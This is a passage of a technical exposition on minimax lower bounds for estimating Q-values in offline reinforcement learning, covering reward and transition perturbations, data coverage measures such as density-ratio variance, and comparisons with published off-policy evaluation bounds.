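The calculation relies on Gaussian noise, although the paper's general set-up allows any noise with similarly thin tails. With some of these distributions, the mean can be estimated much faster. With uniform noise, for example, the midpoint of the smallest and largest recorded rewards estimates the mean to within an error of order $1/N$, so a perturbation of order $1/\sqrt N$ would be easy to detect. The bound therefore applies to Gaussian rewards, or to a class of instances that includes them, and need not hold for every noise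 distribution with the same variance.

### Why the changes follow the visits

Many other perturbations would have the same KL divergence. Let $\delta(z)$ be the change in the reward of pair $z$. A KL divergence of $1/(4N)$ means that the squares of the changes add up to $\sigma_r^2/(2N)$. We want the changes to move the value of $z_0$ as far as possible within that budget. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the limit:

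$$\sum_z U(z_0,z)\,\delta(z)\ \le\ \sqrt{\sum_z U(z_0,z)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_z\delta(z)^2}\ =\ \frac{\sigma(z_0)}{\sigma_r}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{2N}}\ =\ \frac{\sigma(z_0)}{\sqrt{2N}}.$$

The two sides are equal only if $\delta(z)$ is proportional to $U(z_0,z)$, as it is in the construction. For a fixed policy, no other perturbation of the rewards with the same KL divergence changes the value of $z_0$ more. Choosing $z_0$ as the pair with the largest noise variance makes this change as large as possible.

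The amount of budget a change uses grows with the square of the change, while the benefit grows only in proportion to it. Putting the whole budget into one reward is therefore wasteful, even if that reward matters most. The table compares four ways to use the same budget in the cycle.

| Where the rewards rise | Rise in A | Rise in B | Rise in $Q^*(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in B | 0 | 0.0224 | 0.106 |
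| Only in A | 0.0224 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Equally in both states | 0.0158 | 0.0158 | 0.1581 |
| In proportion to $U$ | 0.0166 | 0.0150 | 0.1583 |

Equal changes do almost as well here because the process visits A and B almost equally often. They do much worse in the problem with 1,000 states and random transitions, where the process makes 1.009 discounted visits to its starting state and 0.009 to each of the others. Spreading the budget equally would raise the value of the starting state by 0.007, compared with 0.023 for changes in proportion to $U$.

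### When the optimal policy changes

So far, $\pi$ has been optimal in both instances. But raising rewards in one part of a problem can make a different policy optimal, and then $U$, which depends on $\pi$, no longer describes optimal behaviour in $M'$. Khamaru and colleagues call this the central challenge of their proof when discussing perturbed transitions, but it also arises with perturbed rewards.

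Adding two states to the cycle gives an example of this. State C has one action, which leads back to C. State E has two actions, one leading to A and the other to C. In $M$, the action leading to A is better by 0.05. The state-action pair in C now has the largest noise variance, with $\sigma=10$, so the construction raises only the reward in C, by 0.022. The value of C rises by 0.224, and the value of going from E to C rises by $0.9\times0.224=0.201$. This exceeds the lead of 0.05, so the best action in E changes. The value of acting optimally from E rises by 0.151, but a calculation that kept the old policy would predict no rise.

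The calculation with the old policy is too low here, and it can never be too high. The optimal value is a maximum over all policies, and $\pi$ is one of them. Its value in $M'$ is therefore a lower bound on the optimal value there. The matrix $U$ depends only on the transitions and on $\pi$, neither of which has changed, so the old policy's value is easy to calculate:

$$Q^*_{M'}(z)\ \ge\ Q^\pi_{M'}(z)=\sum_{z'}U(z,z')\,r'(z')=Q^*_M(z)+\sum_{z'}U(z,z')\big(r'(z')-r(z')\big).$$

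The last step holds because $\pi$ is optimal in $M$. At $z_0$, the final sum is $\sigma(z_0)/\sqrt{2N}$, so $Q^*(z_0)$ rises by at least that much. If another policy is better than $\pi$ in $M'$, $Q^*(z_0)$ rises by more.

The printed proof reaches the same inequality through the Bellman equation. In $M'$, the equation takes the maximum over the next actions. If we replace the best next action by the one that $\pi$ chooses, the right-hand side can only get smaller:

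$$Q^*_{M'}\ \ge\ r'+\gamma P^\pi Q^*_{M'}.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $(I-\gamma P^\pi)\,Q^*_{M'}\ge r'$. Multiplying both sides by $U$ gives $Q^*_{M'}\ge U r'$. The inequality keeps its direction because the entries of $U$ are visit counts, which are never negative.

The argument works only because the rewards go up. If they went down by the same amounts, the KL divergence would be the same, but the inequality would only limit how far $Q^*$ falls, and it might hardly fall at all. Take one state with two actions that both lead back to it, each with a mean reward of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, both actions are worth 5. Raising the reward of action 1 by 0.1 raises its value to 6, because the best plan is now to repeat action 1 forever. Lowering the reward by 0.1 instead reduces the value only to $0.4+0.9\times5=4.9$, a tenth as large a change, because the best plan is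 then to take action 1 once and switch to action 2.

The construction therefore works only if the mean rewards can be increased. Khamaru and colleagues let mean rewards be any real numbers, so this is always possible. If the class of problems instead capped mean rewards at 1 and some were already at 1, the alternative might fall outside the class, and the proof would need a different perturbation.

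### The size of the error floor

The lemma turns the difference between the Q-functions into a lower bound on the local risk, with a factor of 1/8. As before, the local risk includes the factor $\sqrt N$, so

$$\text{local risk at }M\ \ge\ \frac18\cdot\sqrt N\cdot\frac{\sigma(z_0)}{\sqrt{2N}}=\frac{\sigma(z_0)}{8\sqrt2}\approx0.088\,\sigma(z_0).$$

Any algorithm has an expected largest error of at least $0.158/8$, or about 0.020, in at least one of the original cycle and the perturbed one. The reward half of the theorem holds for any sample size $N$, but the half that perturbs the transitions needs a minimum $N$, partly because the changed numbers must still be valid probabilities.

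A floor of 0.020 is low. Averaging the recorded rewards and solving for the values gives an expected largest error of 0.19 in the cycle, more than nine times as much. Most of this gap comes from convenient steps in the proof:

- For Gaussian rewards, the squared Hellinger distance is only about a quarter of the KL divergence. The perturbation could therefore be twice as large and still satisfy the lemma, which would give a floor of 0.040. (The one-state example with 100 records shows the same factor of two. The lemma allows $Q^*$ to move by 1.4 there, while this construction moves it by 0.71.)
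- The exact total variation distance between the two datasets is 0.276. Putting this into the two-point bound gives a floor of 0.057, without changing the perturbation at all.
- A perturbation about twice as large, combined with the exact total variation distance, gives 0.076. This is the best that any two-point comparison along this direction can do.

The rest of the gap comes from comparing only two instances. For policy evaluation, which is equivalent to estimating $Q^*$ when each state has a single action, the 2020 paper by Khamaru and colleagues gives the exact local risk for very large datasets, using the older definition that covers all nearby instances. This risk is the expected largest entry of a Gaussian vector, and the rewards contribute exactly $\sigma^2(z)$ to the vector's variance. In the cycle, the risk corresponds to the 0.19 that simple averaging achieves. The bound from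 the construction therefore depends on the right quantity, $\sigma(z_0)/\sqrt N$, but its constant is too small. Using the bound to compare problems, or to work out how the error changes with $N$, is safer than treating 0.020 as a prediction of the error.

### Where the construction came from

The 2021 proof builds on two earlier papers about policy evaluation. Pananjady and Wainwright (2019), in *Instance-dependent ℓ∞-bounds for policy evaluation in tabular reinforcement learning*, proved lower bounds for whole classes of problems, such as all those whose reward noise is below some level. They point out that reward noise alone can make estimation require many samples. For a state that returns to itself, $\sigma=\sigma_r/(1-\gamma)$, so estimating its value to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2)$ noisy rewards, even if the transitions are known. With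 $\varepsilon=0.1$, the expression equals 10,000 when $\gamma=0.9$ and a million when $\gamma=0.99$.

Like any global bound, this one does not reflect large differences between problems in the same class. For example, suppose one problem has 1,000 states that each return to themselves, and another has 1,000 states with equal mean rewards and uniformly random transitions. Both can belong to the same class in Pananjady and Wainwright, where the lower bound is proportional to $\sigma_r/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma_r=1$, the reward noise gives $\sigma=10$ in the first problem and 1.05 in the second, so the first needs about 90 times as many records to reach the same $\sigma/\sqrt N$.

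Khamaru and colleagues (2020) proved a lower bound for each individual problem. They separated changes in the rewards from changes in the transitions, as the 2021 proof does. The policy is fixed in policy evaluation, so its value is $Ur$. A change $\delta$ in the rewards therefore moves the value by exactly $U\delta$, upwards or downwards, and there is no optimal policy to change.

This made the reward half of the 2020 proof very short. The paper measures the difficulty due to reward noise by

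$$\sigma_r\,\max_{\lVert u\rVert_2=1}\ \max_z\,\big\lvert (Uu)(z)\big\rvert,$$

where $u$ ranges over all directions of unit length in which the rewards could change. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this equals $\sigma(z_0)$. The definition already contains the search for the best direction, so the authors needed only one line to prove the bound and never wrote out the perturbed rewards.

The explicit perturbation for the transitions changes each transition probability in proportion to an entry of $U$, taken from the row of the state with the largest noise variance, divided by the corresponding standard deviation times $\sqrt{2N}$. The 2021 paper uses the same pattern for the rewards. For $Q^*$, it had to add the inequality for the old policy, which makes the construction work even when the best actions change.

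## How does the data distribution set the size of the bound?

The construction for balanced data relied on equal numbers of records for every state-action pair. Real logs are rarely balanced. Doctors, for example, give some doses far more often than others. A learner has fewer records from which to detect a change in the reward for a rare pair than for a common one, so a perturbation can change the rewards of rare pairs more and still go unnoticed.

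### The same budget with uneven data

Suppose the dataset contains $n$ independent transitions, with each state-action pair $z$ drawn from $\mu$. As before, $M'$ differs from $M$ only by a change $\delta(z)$ in the mean rewards, and the reward noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma_r$. A record of pair $z$ adds $\delta(z)^2/(2\sigma_r^2)$ to the KL divergence, and a fraction $\mu(z)$ of the records show that pair. The divergence between the two datasets is therefore

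$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{n}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_z\mu(z)\,\delta(z)^2.$$

We keep the budget of 1/4 from the balanced case, so the weighted sum of squares must equal $\sigma_r^2/(2n)$. The aim is still to raise the value of a chosen pair $z_0$ as far as possible. The matrix $U$ again contains the discounted numbers of visits under $\pi$, an optimal policy in $M$. Multiplying and dividing by $\sqrt{\mu(z)}$ before applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

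$$\sum_z U(z_0,z)\,\delta(z)=\sum_z\frac{U(z_0,z)}{\sqrt{\mu(z)}}\cdot\sqrt{\mu(z)}\,\delta(z)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma_r}{\sqrt{2n}}\sqrt{\sum_z\frac{U(z_0,z)^2}{\mu(z)}}.$$

The two sides are equal when $\delta(z)$ is proportional to $U(z_0,z)/\mu(z)$. The best perturbation is therefore large for pairs that the policy visits often but that rarely appear in the dataset. It still only raises rewards, so the earlier argument about changing optimal policies applies, and $Q^*(z_0)$ rises by at least the amount on the right-hand side.

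With a KL divergence of 1/4, Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to 0.35. The two-point bound then gives an error floor of about a third of the separation between the Q-functions. The squared floor scales with

$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}\sum_z\frac{U(z_0,z)^2}{\mu(z)}.$$

For balanced data, $\mu(z)=1/(SA)$ and $n=N\times SA$, which gives back the earlier result.

### The density-ratio variance

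Let $d(z)=(1-\gamma)\,U(z_0,z)$ be the occupancy of $\pi$ for a process that starts at $z_0$. The ratio $d(z)/\mu(z)$ compares how often the policy visits a pair with how often the data show it. Averaged over the dataset, this ratio is always 1, because $\sum_z\mu(z)\,d(z)/\mu(z)=\sum_z d(z)=1$. The average of its square is therefore 1 plus its variance:

$$\sum_z\frac{d(z)^2}{\mu(z)}=1+\chi^2,\qquad \chi^2=\mathrm{Var}_\mu\!\left(\frac{d}{\mu}\right).$$

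The quantity $\chi^2$ is the density-ratio variance, also known as the chi-square divergence. It is zero when the data show every pair exactly as often as the policy visits it, and positive otherwise. Substituting it into the bound gives

$$(\text{separation})^2=\frac{1}{2n}\cdot\frac{\sigma_r^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\big(1+\chi^2\big).$$

The effective sample size is $n/(1+\chi^2)$, the number of records that would produce the same separation if their frequencies matched the policy's.

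With balanced data and $\gamma=0.9$, the problem with 1,000 states that each return to themselves needed about 90 times as many records as the problem with 1,000 randomly connected states. The density-ratio variance also explains this difference. When a policy stays in one state, only one record in a thousand is useful, so $1+\chi^2$ is 1,000. In the randomly connected problem, the policy visits every state, and $1+\chi^2$ is 11.

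### The two-state cycle again

In the two-state cycle, again with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\sigma_r=1$, a process that starts in A has an occupancy of 0.526 in A and 0.474 in B. Suppose there are still 2,000 records in total, but 90% are now for A and 10% for B. Then

$$1+\chi^2=\frac{0.526^2}{0.9}+\frac{0.474^2}{0.1}=0.31+2.24=2.55.$$

The factor was 1.00 with balanced data. When the data is unbalanced, the effective sample size falls to about 780, and the separation in $Q^*(A)$ grows from 0.158 to 0.253. The exact total variation distance is still about 0.28, so the error floor rises in proportion to the separation, from 0.057 to about 0.091.

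Nearly all of this comes from B, which now has 200 records instead of 1,000. The best perturbation raises the reward by 0.047 in B and by only 0.006 in A. With the same budget, a perturbation of the old shape, proportional to $U$ alone, would move $Q^*(A)$ by only 0.152.

The choice of $z_0$ now matters too. The value of B is harder to estimate than the value of A because a process that starts in B visits B slightly more often. For $z_0=B$, the factor is 3.02 and the separation is 0.275.

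The table shows what happens to $Q^*(A)$ as B becomes rarer, with the total still at 2,000 records.

| Share of records from B | Expected records from B | $1+\chi^2$ | Effective sample size | Separation in $Q^*(A)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,994 | 0.158 |
| 10% | 200 | 2.55 | 784 | 0.253 |
| 1% | 20 | 22.7 | 88 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 225 | 9 | 2.37 |

### Noise and coverage

The bound contains two quantities called variance. When the data match the policy, the noise variance is $\sigma_r^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 100 in the cycle. The density-ratio variance depends only on the occupancy and the data distribution, so it would be the same if every reward were exact. In the uneven cycle, the squared separation is $100\times2.55/4{,}000=0.064$, so the separation is 0.253.

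This simple product holds only if the noise is equally strong everywhere. If pair $z$ has its own noise variance $\sigma^2(z)$, the multiplication happens pair by pair, and the sum becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_z\frac{d(z)^2\,\sigma^2(z)}{\mu(z)}.$$

Poor coverage of a pair does little harm if its rewards are nearly exact. Suppose the noise in B has a standard deviation of only 0.1. Moving from balanced data to 90% A and 10% B then reduces the separation in $Q^*(A)$ from 0.118 to 0.091, because the extra records go to A, the noisier state. The density-ratio variance still rises from almost zero to 1.55, so the data would look worse if judged by that variance alone.

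### The largest ratio

Many theorems summarise coverage by the largest ratio instead of the variance. The single-policy concentrability is

$$C^*=\max_{z}\frac{d(z)}{\mu(z)},$$

where $d$ is the occupancy of an optimal policy. If both quantities use the same starting point, then

$$1+\chi^2=\sum_z d(z)\cdot\frac{d(z)}{\mu(z)}\ \le\ C^*\sum_z d(z)=C^*.$$

In the uneven cycle with a start in A, $C^*$ is $0.474/0.1=4.74$, while $1+\chi^2$ is 2.55.

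Rashidinejad and colleagues use $C^*$ to describe a range of datasets. When $C^*=1$, the data come from an optimal expert. If every state-action pair has a frequency of at least $\mu_{\min}$, then $C^*$ is at most $1/\mu_{\min}$. Other versions of concentrability take the maximum over all policies, which requires the data to cover much more than one good policy.

The bound can be much smaller than the largest ratio, $C^*$, suggests. Suppose that the optimal policy spends 1% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, and that the data match it almost perfectly everywhere else. Then $C^*$ is 100, but $1+\chi^2$ is only about 2. Dividing $n$ by $C^*$ gives an effective sample size of 1% of $n$, when it is actually about half of $n$. Yin and Wang (2021) make the same objection to $C^*$ in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, because many pairs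 may have ratios far below the maximum. Their bound on policy loss keeps a separate ratio and noise variance for each pair.

### Comparison with published bounds

Bounds of this form are well known for off-policy evaluation, which means estimating the value of a target policy from data that another policy generated. This task is easier than estimating $Q^*$, because the analyst knows which policy to evaluate. But the derivation above changes the rewards while holding $\pi$ fixed, so it should agree with the results for off-policy evaluation.

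Jiang and Li, in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), proved a Cramér–Rao bound, which is a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimator. They considered a process with $H$ steps in which each state can occur at only one step and the reward arrives at the end. For one trajectory, the main part of the bound is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{P_1(s_t,a_t)}{P_0(s_t,a_t)}\right)^{2}\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big)\right].$$

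Here $P_1$ is the probability of a state-action pair under the target policy, $P_0$ is its probability under the policy that produced the data, and $V$ is the value of the target policy. A squared occupancy ratio again multiplies a variance due to noise. The noise here comes from random transitions, because the final transition includes all the randomness in the rewards.

Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, extended this to continuous states and to noisy rewards at every step. If $w_t$ is the occupancy ratio at step $t$, their efficiency bound is

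$$\mathrm{Var}\big(V(s_0)\big)+\sum_t\mathbb{E}\Big[w_t^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(r_t+V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big)\Big].$$

The bound also applies to biased estimators. In the limit of large $n$, no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error, over instances within a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$, that is below this number when multiplied by $n$. The term $\mathrm{Var}(V(s_0))$ arises because the distribution of starting states is unknown. It disappears when the starting point is fixed, as it is for a Q-value.

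The formulas agree in a simple case with ten steps, deterministic transitions, a fixed start, reward noise with variance 1, and data from the target policy. The efficiency bound is 10, so the squared error is at least about 10 divided by the number of trajectories. Each trajectory contains ten transitions, so this bound equals 100 divided by the number of transitions. The noise variance $\sigma_r^2/(1-\gamma)^2$ is also 100 for an effective horizon of ten.

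These bounds are for large samples. Mou, Wainwright and Bartlett (2022), in *Off-policy estimation of linear functionals*, proved a version for finite samples in problems with a single step, where the learner sees a state, an action and a reward. The local minimax risk for the mean squared error is at least a constant times

$$\frac1n\left\{\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_a g(x,a)\,r(x,a)\Big)+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a\frac{g(x,a)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\sigma^2(x,a)\Big]\right\}.$$

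In this formula, $g$ contains the target policy's action probabilities, $\pi_0$ is the policy that chose the recorded actions, and $x$ is the state. The second term equals the pair-by-pair sum above with $\gamma=0$. The theorem also requires that, for each pair, the alternatives be allowed to differ from the given instance by at least an amount proportional to $g\sigma^2/\pi_0$. This is the shape of the best perturbation when the noise varies.

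Mou, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel-based off-policy estimation without overlap*, solve almost the same optimisation problem as the one here. They use Le Cam's two-point method and maximise the change in the target subject to $\mathbb{E}_\mu[\delta^2/\sigma^2]\le1/(4n)$. The budget here is $1/(2n)$, and this difference affects only the constant. Their version can also restrict $\delta$ to a class of functions, such as smooth ones.

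| Bound | Problem | Noise that the squared ratio multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| Reward perturbation | $Q^*$ from independent transitions | Reward |
| Jiang and Li | Value of a given policy, $H$ steps, unbiased estimators | Value of the next state |
| Kallus and Uehara | Value of a given policy, finite number of steps, large $n$ | Reward plus value of the next state |
| Mou and colleagues (2022) | Value of a given policy, one step, finite $n$ | Reward |

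### What the Markov property is worth

The occupancy ratio appears in these bounds only because the analyst assumes that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. Without it, Jiang and Li's bound instead contains the ratio for the whole history, which is the product of the action-probability ratios at every step so far.

Suppose a treatment rule always chooses an action that doctors choose half the time, for all 17 windows of a typical stay in the sepsis data. The probability that a patient's whole treatment agrees with the rule is 1 in $2^{17}$, or 1 in 131,072, so the dataset, with about 12,600 patients, probably contains no such patient. The average squared ratio at the last step is 131,072, but the average squared occupancy ratio is only 2 at every step if the Markov property holds and the rule leads to the same mix of states as the doctors' choices.

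Kallus and Uehara prove that, in a Markov process, the efficiency bound grows no faster than the square of the number of steps if the occupancy ratios and rewards stay bounded. Without the Markov property, it generally grows exponentially. But bounded occupancy ratios are a strong requirement over a long treatment, because even in a Markov process, the ratios can be very large for a rule that steers patients into states the doctors' patients rarely reached.

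In a companion paper, *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kallus and Uehara (2019) consider processes that never end. If the process may depend on its full history, their guarantee holds only if the product of the ratios grows more slowly than $\gamma^{-t}$. For $\gamma=0.9$, a constant per-step ratio would have to be below 1.11. If the process is Markov and its rules do not change over time, even one long trajectory can be enough for an accurate estimate. The best mean squared error is then of order $1/(NT)$ for $N$ trajectories of length $T$, provided that the ratios stay bounded and the influence of the starting state gradually fades.

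Jiang and Li nevertheless put the history-based bound first because, they argue, every assumption made during evaluation makes the estimate less credible. Assuming the Markov property gives a much smaller lower bound, but that bound is irrelevant if the recorded state omits something that affects later outcomes.

### When a needed pair is missing

In the cycle, B's share of the data can fall to zero. Changing B's reward by any amount then adds nothing to the KL divergence. Suppose mean rewards can range from 0 to 1, and compare an instance in which B's reward is 0 with one in which it is 1. Both produce the same distribution of datasets, so the total variation distance is zero. The value of B differs by 5.26 between the two instances, so the two-point bound gives an error floor of 2.63. Increasing the dataset from 2,000 records to two billion would not lower this floor, because none of the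 records are about B.

Missing coverage therefore affects the lower bound differently from a small effective sample size. The bound eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ if $\mu(B)$ is positive, even at one in a million, but does not depend on $n$ if $\mu(B)$ is zero.

When error is measured as the largest error in $Q^*$, any missing pair causes this problem, whether or not a good policy would use it. A pair's Q-value always includes the reward at that pair, so it is uncertain if that reward is unknown. Estimating only the optimal value requires less coverage. Yin and Wang describe coverage of one optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption that makes it possible to estimate the optimal value accurately. This amounts to assuming that $C^*$ is finite.

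A problem with one state illustrates both points. Two actions lead back to the state, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and the data contain only action 1, which has a mean reward of 0.5. If action 1 is optimal, $C^*$ is finite and the optimal value is 5, which can be estimated from the data. But the Q-value of action 2 could be anything from 4.5 to 5, because its mean reward could be anything from 0 to 0.5 without making it the better choice. Any estimate of that Q-value therefore has a worst-case error of at least 0.25, however much data there is.

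But action 2 might also pay 1, in which case the optimal value is 10 and the data would look the same. Assuming that $C^*$ is finite excludes this possibility, but nothing in the data supports that assumption. Justifying it requires knowing from another source that the untried action is no better.

### Weak overlap

With finitely many pairs, $1+\chi^2$ is infinite only if a needed pair is missing from the data. With continuous states, it can be infinite even when the data cover every region, if coverage thins too quickly near some point. Statisticians call this weak overlap. Kallus and Uehara note that an infinite efficiency bound rules out consistent estimation at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but slower learning may still be possible.

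The 2023 paper by Mou and colleagues gives an example of how much more slowly the error shrinks when the average squared ratio of target to data frequencies is infinite. The state $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and the ratio grows like $(1-x)^{-\alpha}$ near $x=1$. Its average square is finite for $\alpha<1$ and infinite for $\alpha>1$. They assume that the mean outcome is a fairly regular function of $x$, so records from nearby states give some information about states with little data. For $\alpha>1$, the best mean squared error shrinks like $n^{-3/(\alpha+2)}$ instead of $n^{-1}$.

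For $\alpha=2$, the predicted exponent is −0.75, and the kernel-based estimator reached −0.76 in simulations. At the predicted rate, halving the typical error takes about 6.3 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each recorded outcome by the probability of observing it. It behaved erratically in the same simulations because a few records received enormous weights.

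The slower rate depends on the regularity assumption. If the outcome at one state is unrelated to the outcomes at its neighbours, records from nearby states don't help. *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference* (van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues, 2025) takes a related approach to decision processes with many steps. It restricts the form of the Q-function, which can make estimates more precise under weak overlap if the restriction is correct.

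Coverage can matter even when the rewards contain no noise. Mou and colleagues (2022) study one-step problems with at least as many states as records. Without noise, the worst-case mean squared error for an average over all states is still at least a constant times $\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sum_a g(x,a)^2/\pi_0(a\mid x)\big]$, because the learner sees too few examples of each state to learn the reward function. Unlike the bound for a missing state-action pair, this one falls as the number of records $n$ grows, because every record provides a random sample of the quantity being averaged.

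### Data from a system that learns

Some logs come from programs that adjusted their choices as they went along, such as a recommendation system that gradually stops showing unpopular items. Each recorded action then depends on earlier rewards, so the records are not independent. The reward construction still works, because the KL divergence adds up step by step even for dependent records:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{2\sigma_r^2}\sum_z\mathbb{E}_M\big[n(z)\big]\,\delta(z)^2,$$

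where $n(z)$ is the number of records of pair $z$. The whole derivation goes through if $\mu(z)$ stands for the expected share of records that show $z$ under the original instance. The same formula covers logs made up of trajectories, so this lower bound does not depend on the transitions being isolated from one another.

Lee and Ma (2024), in *Off-policy estimation with adaptively collected data*, state a local minimax bound for one-step problems of this kind. It has the same form as the 2022 bound by Mou and colleagues, except that the squared ratio is averaged over time. They assume the program's action probabilities always stay within a factor $K$ of those given by some schedule of policies that ignores past results. The constant in their bound depends only on $K$.

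The theorem cannot hold for every schedule. Suppose a program is set in advance to choose action 1 with probability 0.5 for the first half of the records and 0.001 for the second half. Then $K=1$, and the time-averaged term is $(2+1{,}000)/2=501$. With noise variance 1, the theorem would require the mean squared error for the average reward of action 1 to be at least a constant times $501/n$. But the plain average of all recorded rewards for action 1 has an error variance of about $4/n$, since roughly a quarter of the records show that action. Lowering the 0.001 toward zero increases the 501 without limit and barely changes the 4, so no constant that depends only on $K$ can work.

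The bound holds if the action probabilities also stay within a fixed factor of one another over time. Otherwise, the expected share of records is the better measure of coverage. In this example that share is 0.25, so the lower bound on the squared error is of order $4/n$, in line with what the plain average achieves.

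## How close do these bounds come to what algorithms achieve?

All the lower bounds so far come from perturbing the rewards. An algorithm usually has to learn the transitions as well, and over long horizons that is the harder task. A fair comparison with algorithms therefore also needs a lower bound that comes from perturbing the transition probabilities.

### What reward perturbations miss

With $N$ records of every state-action pair, the reward construction gives a lower bound on the error proportional to $\sigma(z_0)/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma(z_0)$ is at most $\sigma_r/(1-\gamma)$. If the reward noise has constant size, the bound is therefore at most of order $1/((1-\gamma)\sqrt N)$. If the rewards are noiseless, the bound is zero for any pair in the data, because one record is enough to determine that pair's reward.

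But values can be hard to estimate even when every reward is known. In the earlier example, a state gives a reward of 1 at each step until the process moves permanently to a state with no reward. If the probability of staying is $p=26/27\approx0.963$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first state has value $1/(1-\gamma p)=7.5$. A thousand records of that state contain about 37 departures, give or take 6, so the estimated departure rate is typically off by 16%. The resulting percentage error in the value is about a quarter as large, which gives a standard error of 0.30.

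The error grows quickly with the horizon. Let $p=(4\gamma-1)/(3\gamma)$, so that the process stays for about three effective horizons on average. The data then contain roughly $N(1-\gamma)/3$ departures, and the relative error in the departure rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)}$. The value itself is proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its error is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)}}=\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt N}.$$

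The table compares the two sources of error. Dividing each number by $\sqrt N$ gives a standard error.

| $\gamma$ | Largest possible reward noise, $\sigma_r=1$ | Transition noise in this example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 323 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,260 |

### The worst case

Azar, Munos and Kappen built their hard instances from states of this kind in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2012). At the time, the best guarantee for estimating $Q^*$ needed samples proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^4$, while the best lower bound was proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, the same as for reward noise. For $\gamma=0.99$, the two differ by a factor of 10,000. Azar and colleagues improved both to $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which corresponds to an error of order $1/((1-\gamma)^{1.5}\sqrt N)$.

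The error grows no faster than $(1-\gamma)^{-1.5}$ because the variance of the total discounted reward is limited. Azar and colleagues use the fact that this variance satisfies a Bellman equation of its own, in which the variance of the next state's value takes the place of the reward. The total reward lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so its variance is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Errors accumulate over about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If the variance is spread equally over these steps, the next state's value has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ at each one, and adding these up gives $(1-\gamma)^{-1.5}$. Bounding each step separately would suggest a power of 2 instead of 1.5, since the values of possible next states can differ by as much as $1/(1-\gamma)$.

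The published proof of the lower bound has a gap. Zurek and Chen (2026) point out in *Bellman Residual Bracketing* that the 2013 journal version considers only estimators that estimate each state-action pair's value from that pair's own records. But in the hard instances all pairs share the same unknown probability, so records of one pair are informative about the others. The 2012 version has the same flaw. A learner that pooled all the records would need only about $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ in total, rather than that many per pair. The dependence on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ is sound, but the proof does not establish the factor $SA$.

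Zurek and Chen prove a replacement bound for learned policies. Chen, Chi and colleagues give a new proof, based on Fano's inequality, that is meant to cover both policies and $Q^*$, but their family of instances works only for policies. Every rewarding state has one action that keeps the agent there with probability $p+\alpha$. Only the identity of that action changes between instances, so the optimal state values are the same in all of them. At $\gamma=0.9$, the Q-functions differ by only about $0.3\varepsilon$, while the proof needs a difference of more than $2\varepsilon$.

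A small change to the family repairs the proof. In the base instance, every action in the $S-1$ rewarding states stays with probability $p$. Each alternative raises this to $p+\alpha$ for one action in one state, with $\alpha$ of order $(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon$, which is enough to raise the value there by more than $2\varepsilon$. There are $K=(S-1)A$ alternatives. If chance picks one of them, the chi-square divergence between the resulting data and the base data is

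$$\frac1K\left[\left(1+\frac{\alpha^2}{p(1-p)}\right)^{N}-1\right].$$

This is at most $1/\sqrt K$ when $N\le p(1-p)\log K/(2\alpha^2)$. The total variation distance is then at most 1/2, so any estimator has an error above $\varepsilon$ with probability at least 1/4 on some instance. Since $p(1-p)/\alpha^2$ is of order $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, the learner needs at least order $\log(SA)/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ records of every pair.

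The plug-in method, which counts transitions and then solves the estimated problem, achieves this rate. With known rewards, Zurek and Chen prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ its largest error in $Q^*$ is at most

$$37\sqrt{\frac{\log(16SA/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^3N}}.$$

The proof is difficult because the estimated transitions and the estimated values come from the same records. Replacing a given state's estimated value with a fixed number $u$ makes the rest of the estimated problem independent of that state's records. Earlier proofs used a grid of values for $u$, and each extra grid point weakened the guarantee slightly. Zurek and Chen show that the error in the state's Bellman equation always increases with $u$, so controlling it at two endpoints is enough, which removes the last unnecessary logarithmic factors.

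Bounds that match up to constants can still be far apart. For the two-state example, with a 10% chance of an error above $\varepsilon$ allowed, Chen, Chi and colleagues prove that $0.003/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ records per state are too few, while the guarantee by Azar and colleagues requires about $373/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$. Counting departures needs about $0.25/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ when $\gamma=0.9$. Both theorems have the right dependence on $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, but neither gives a good estimate of how much data to collect.

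### Perturbing the transitions

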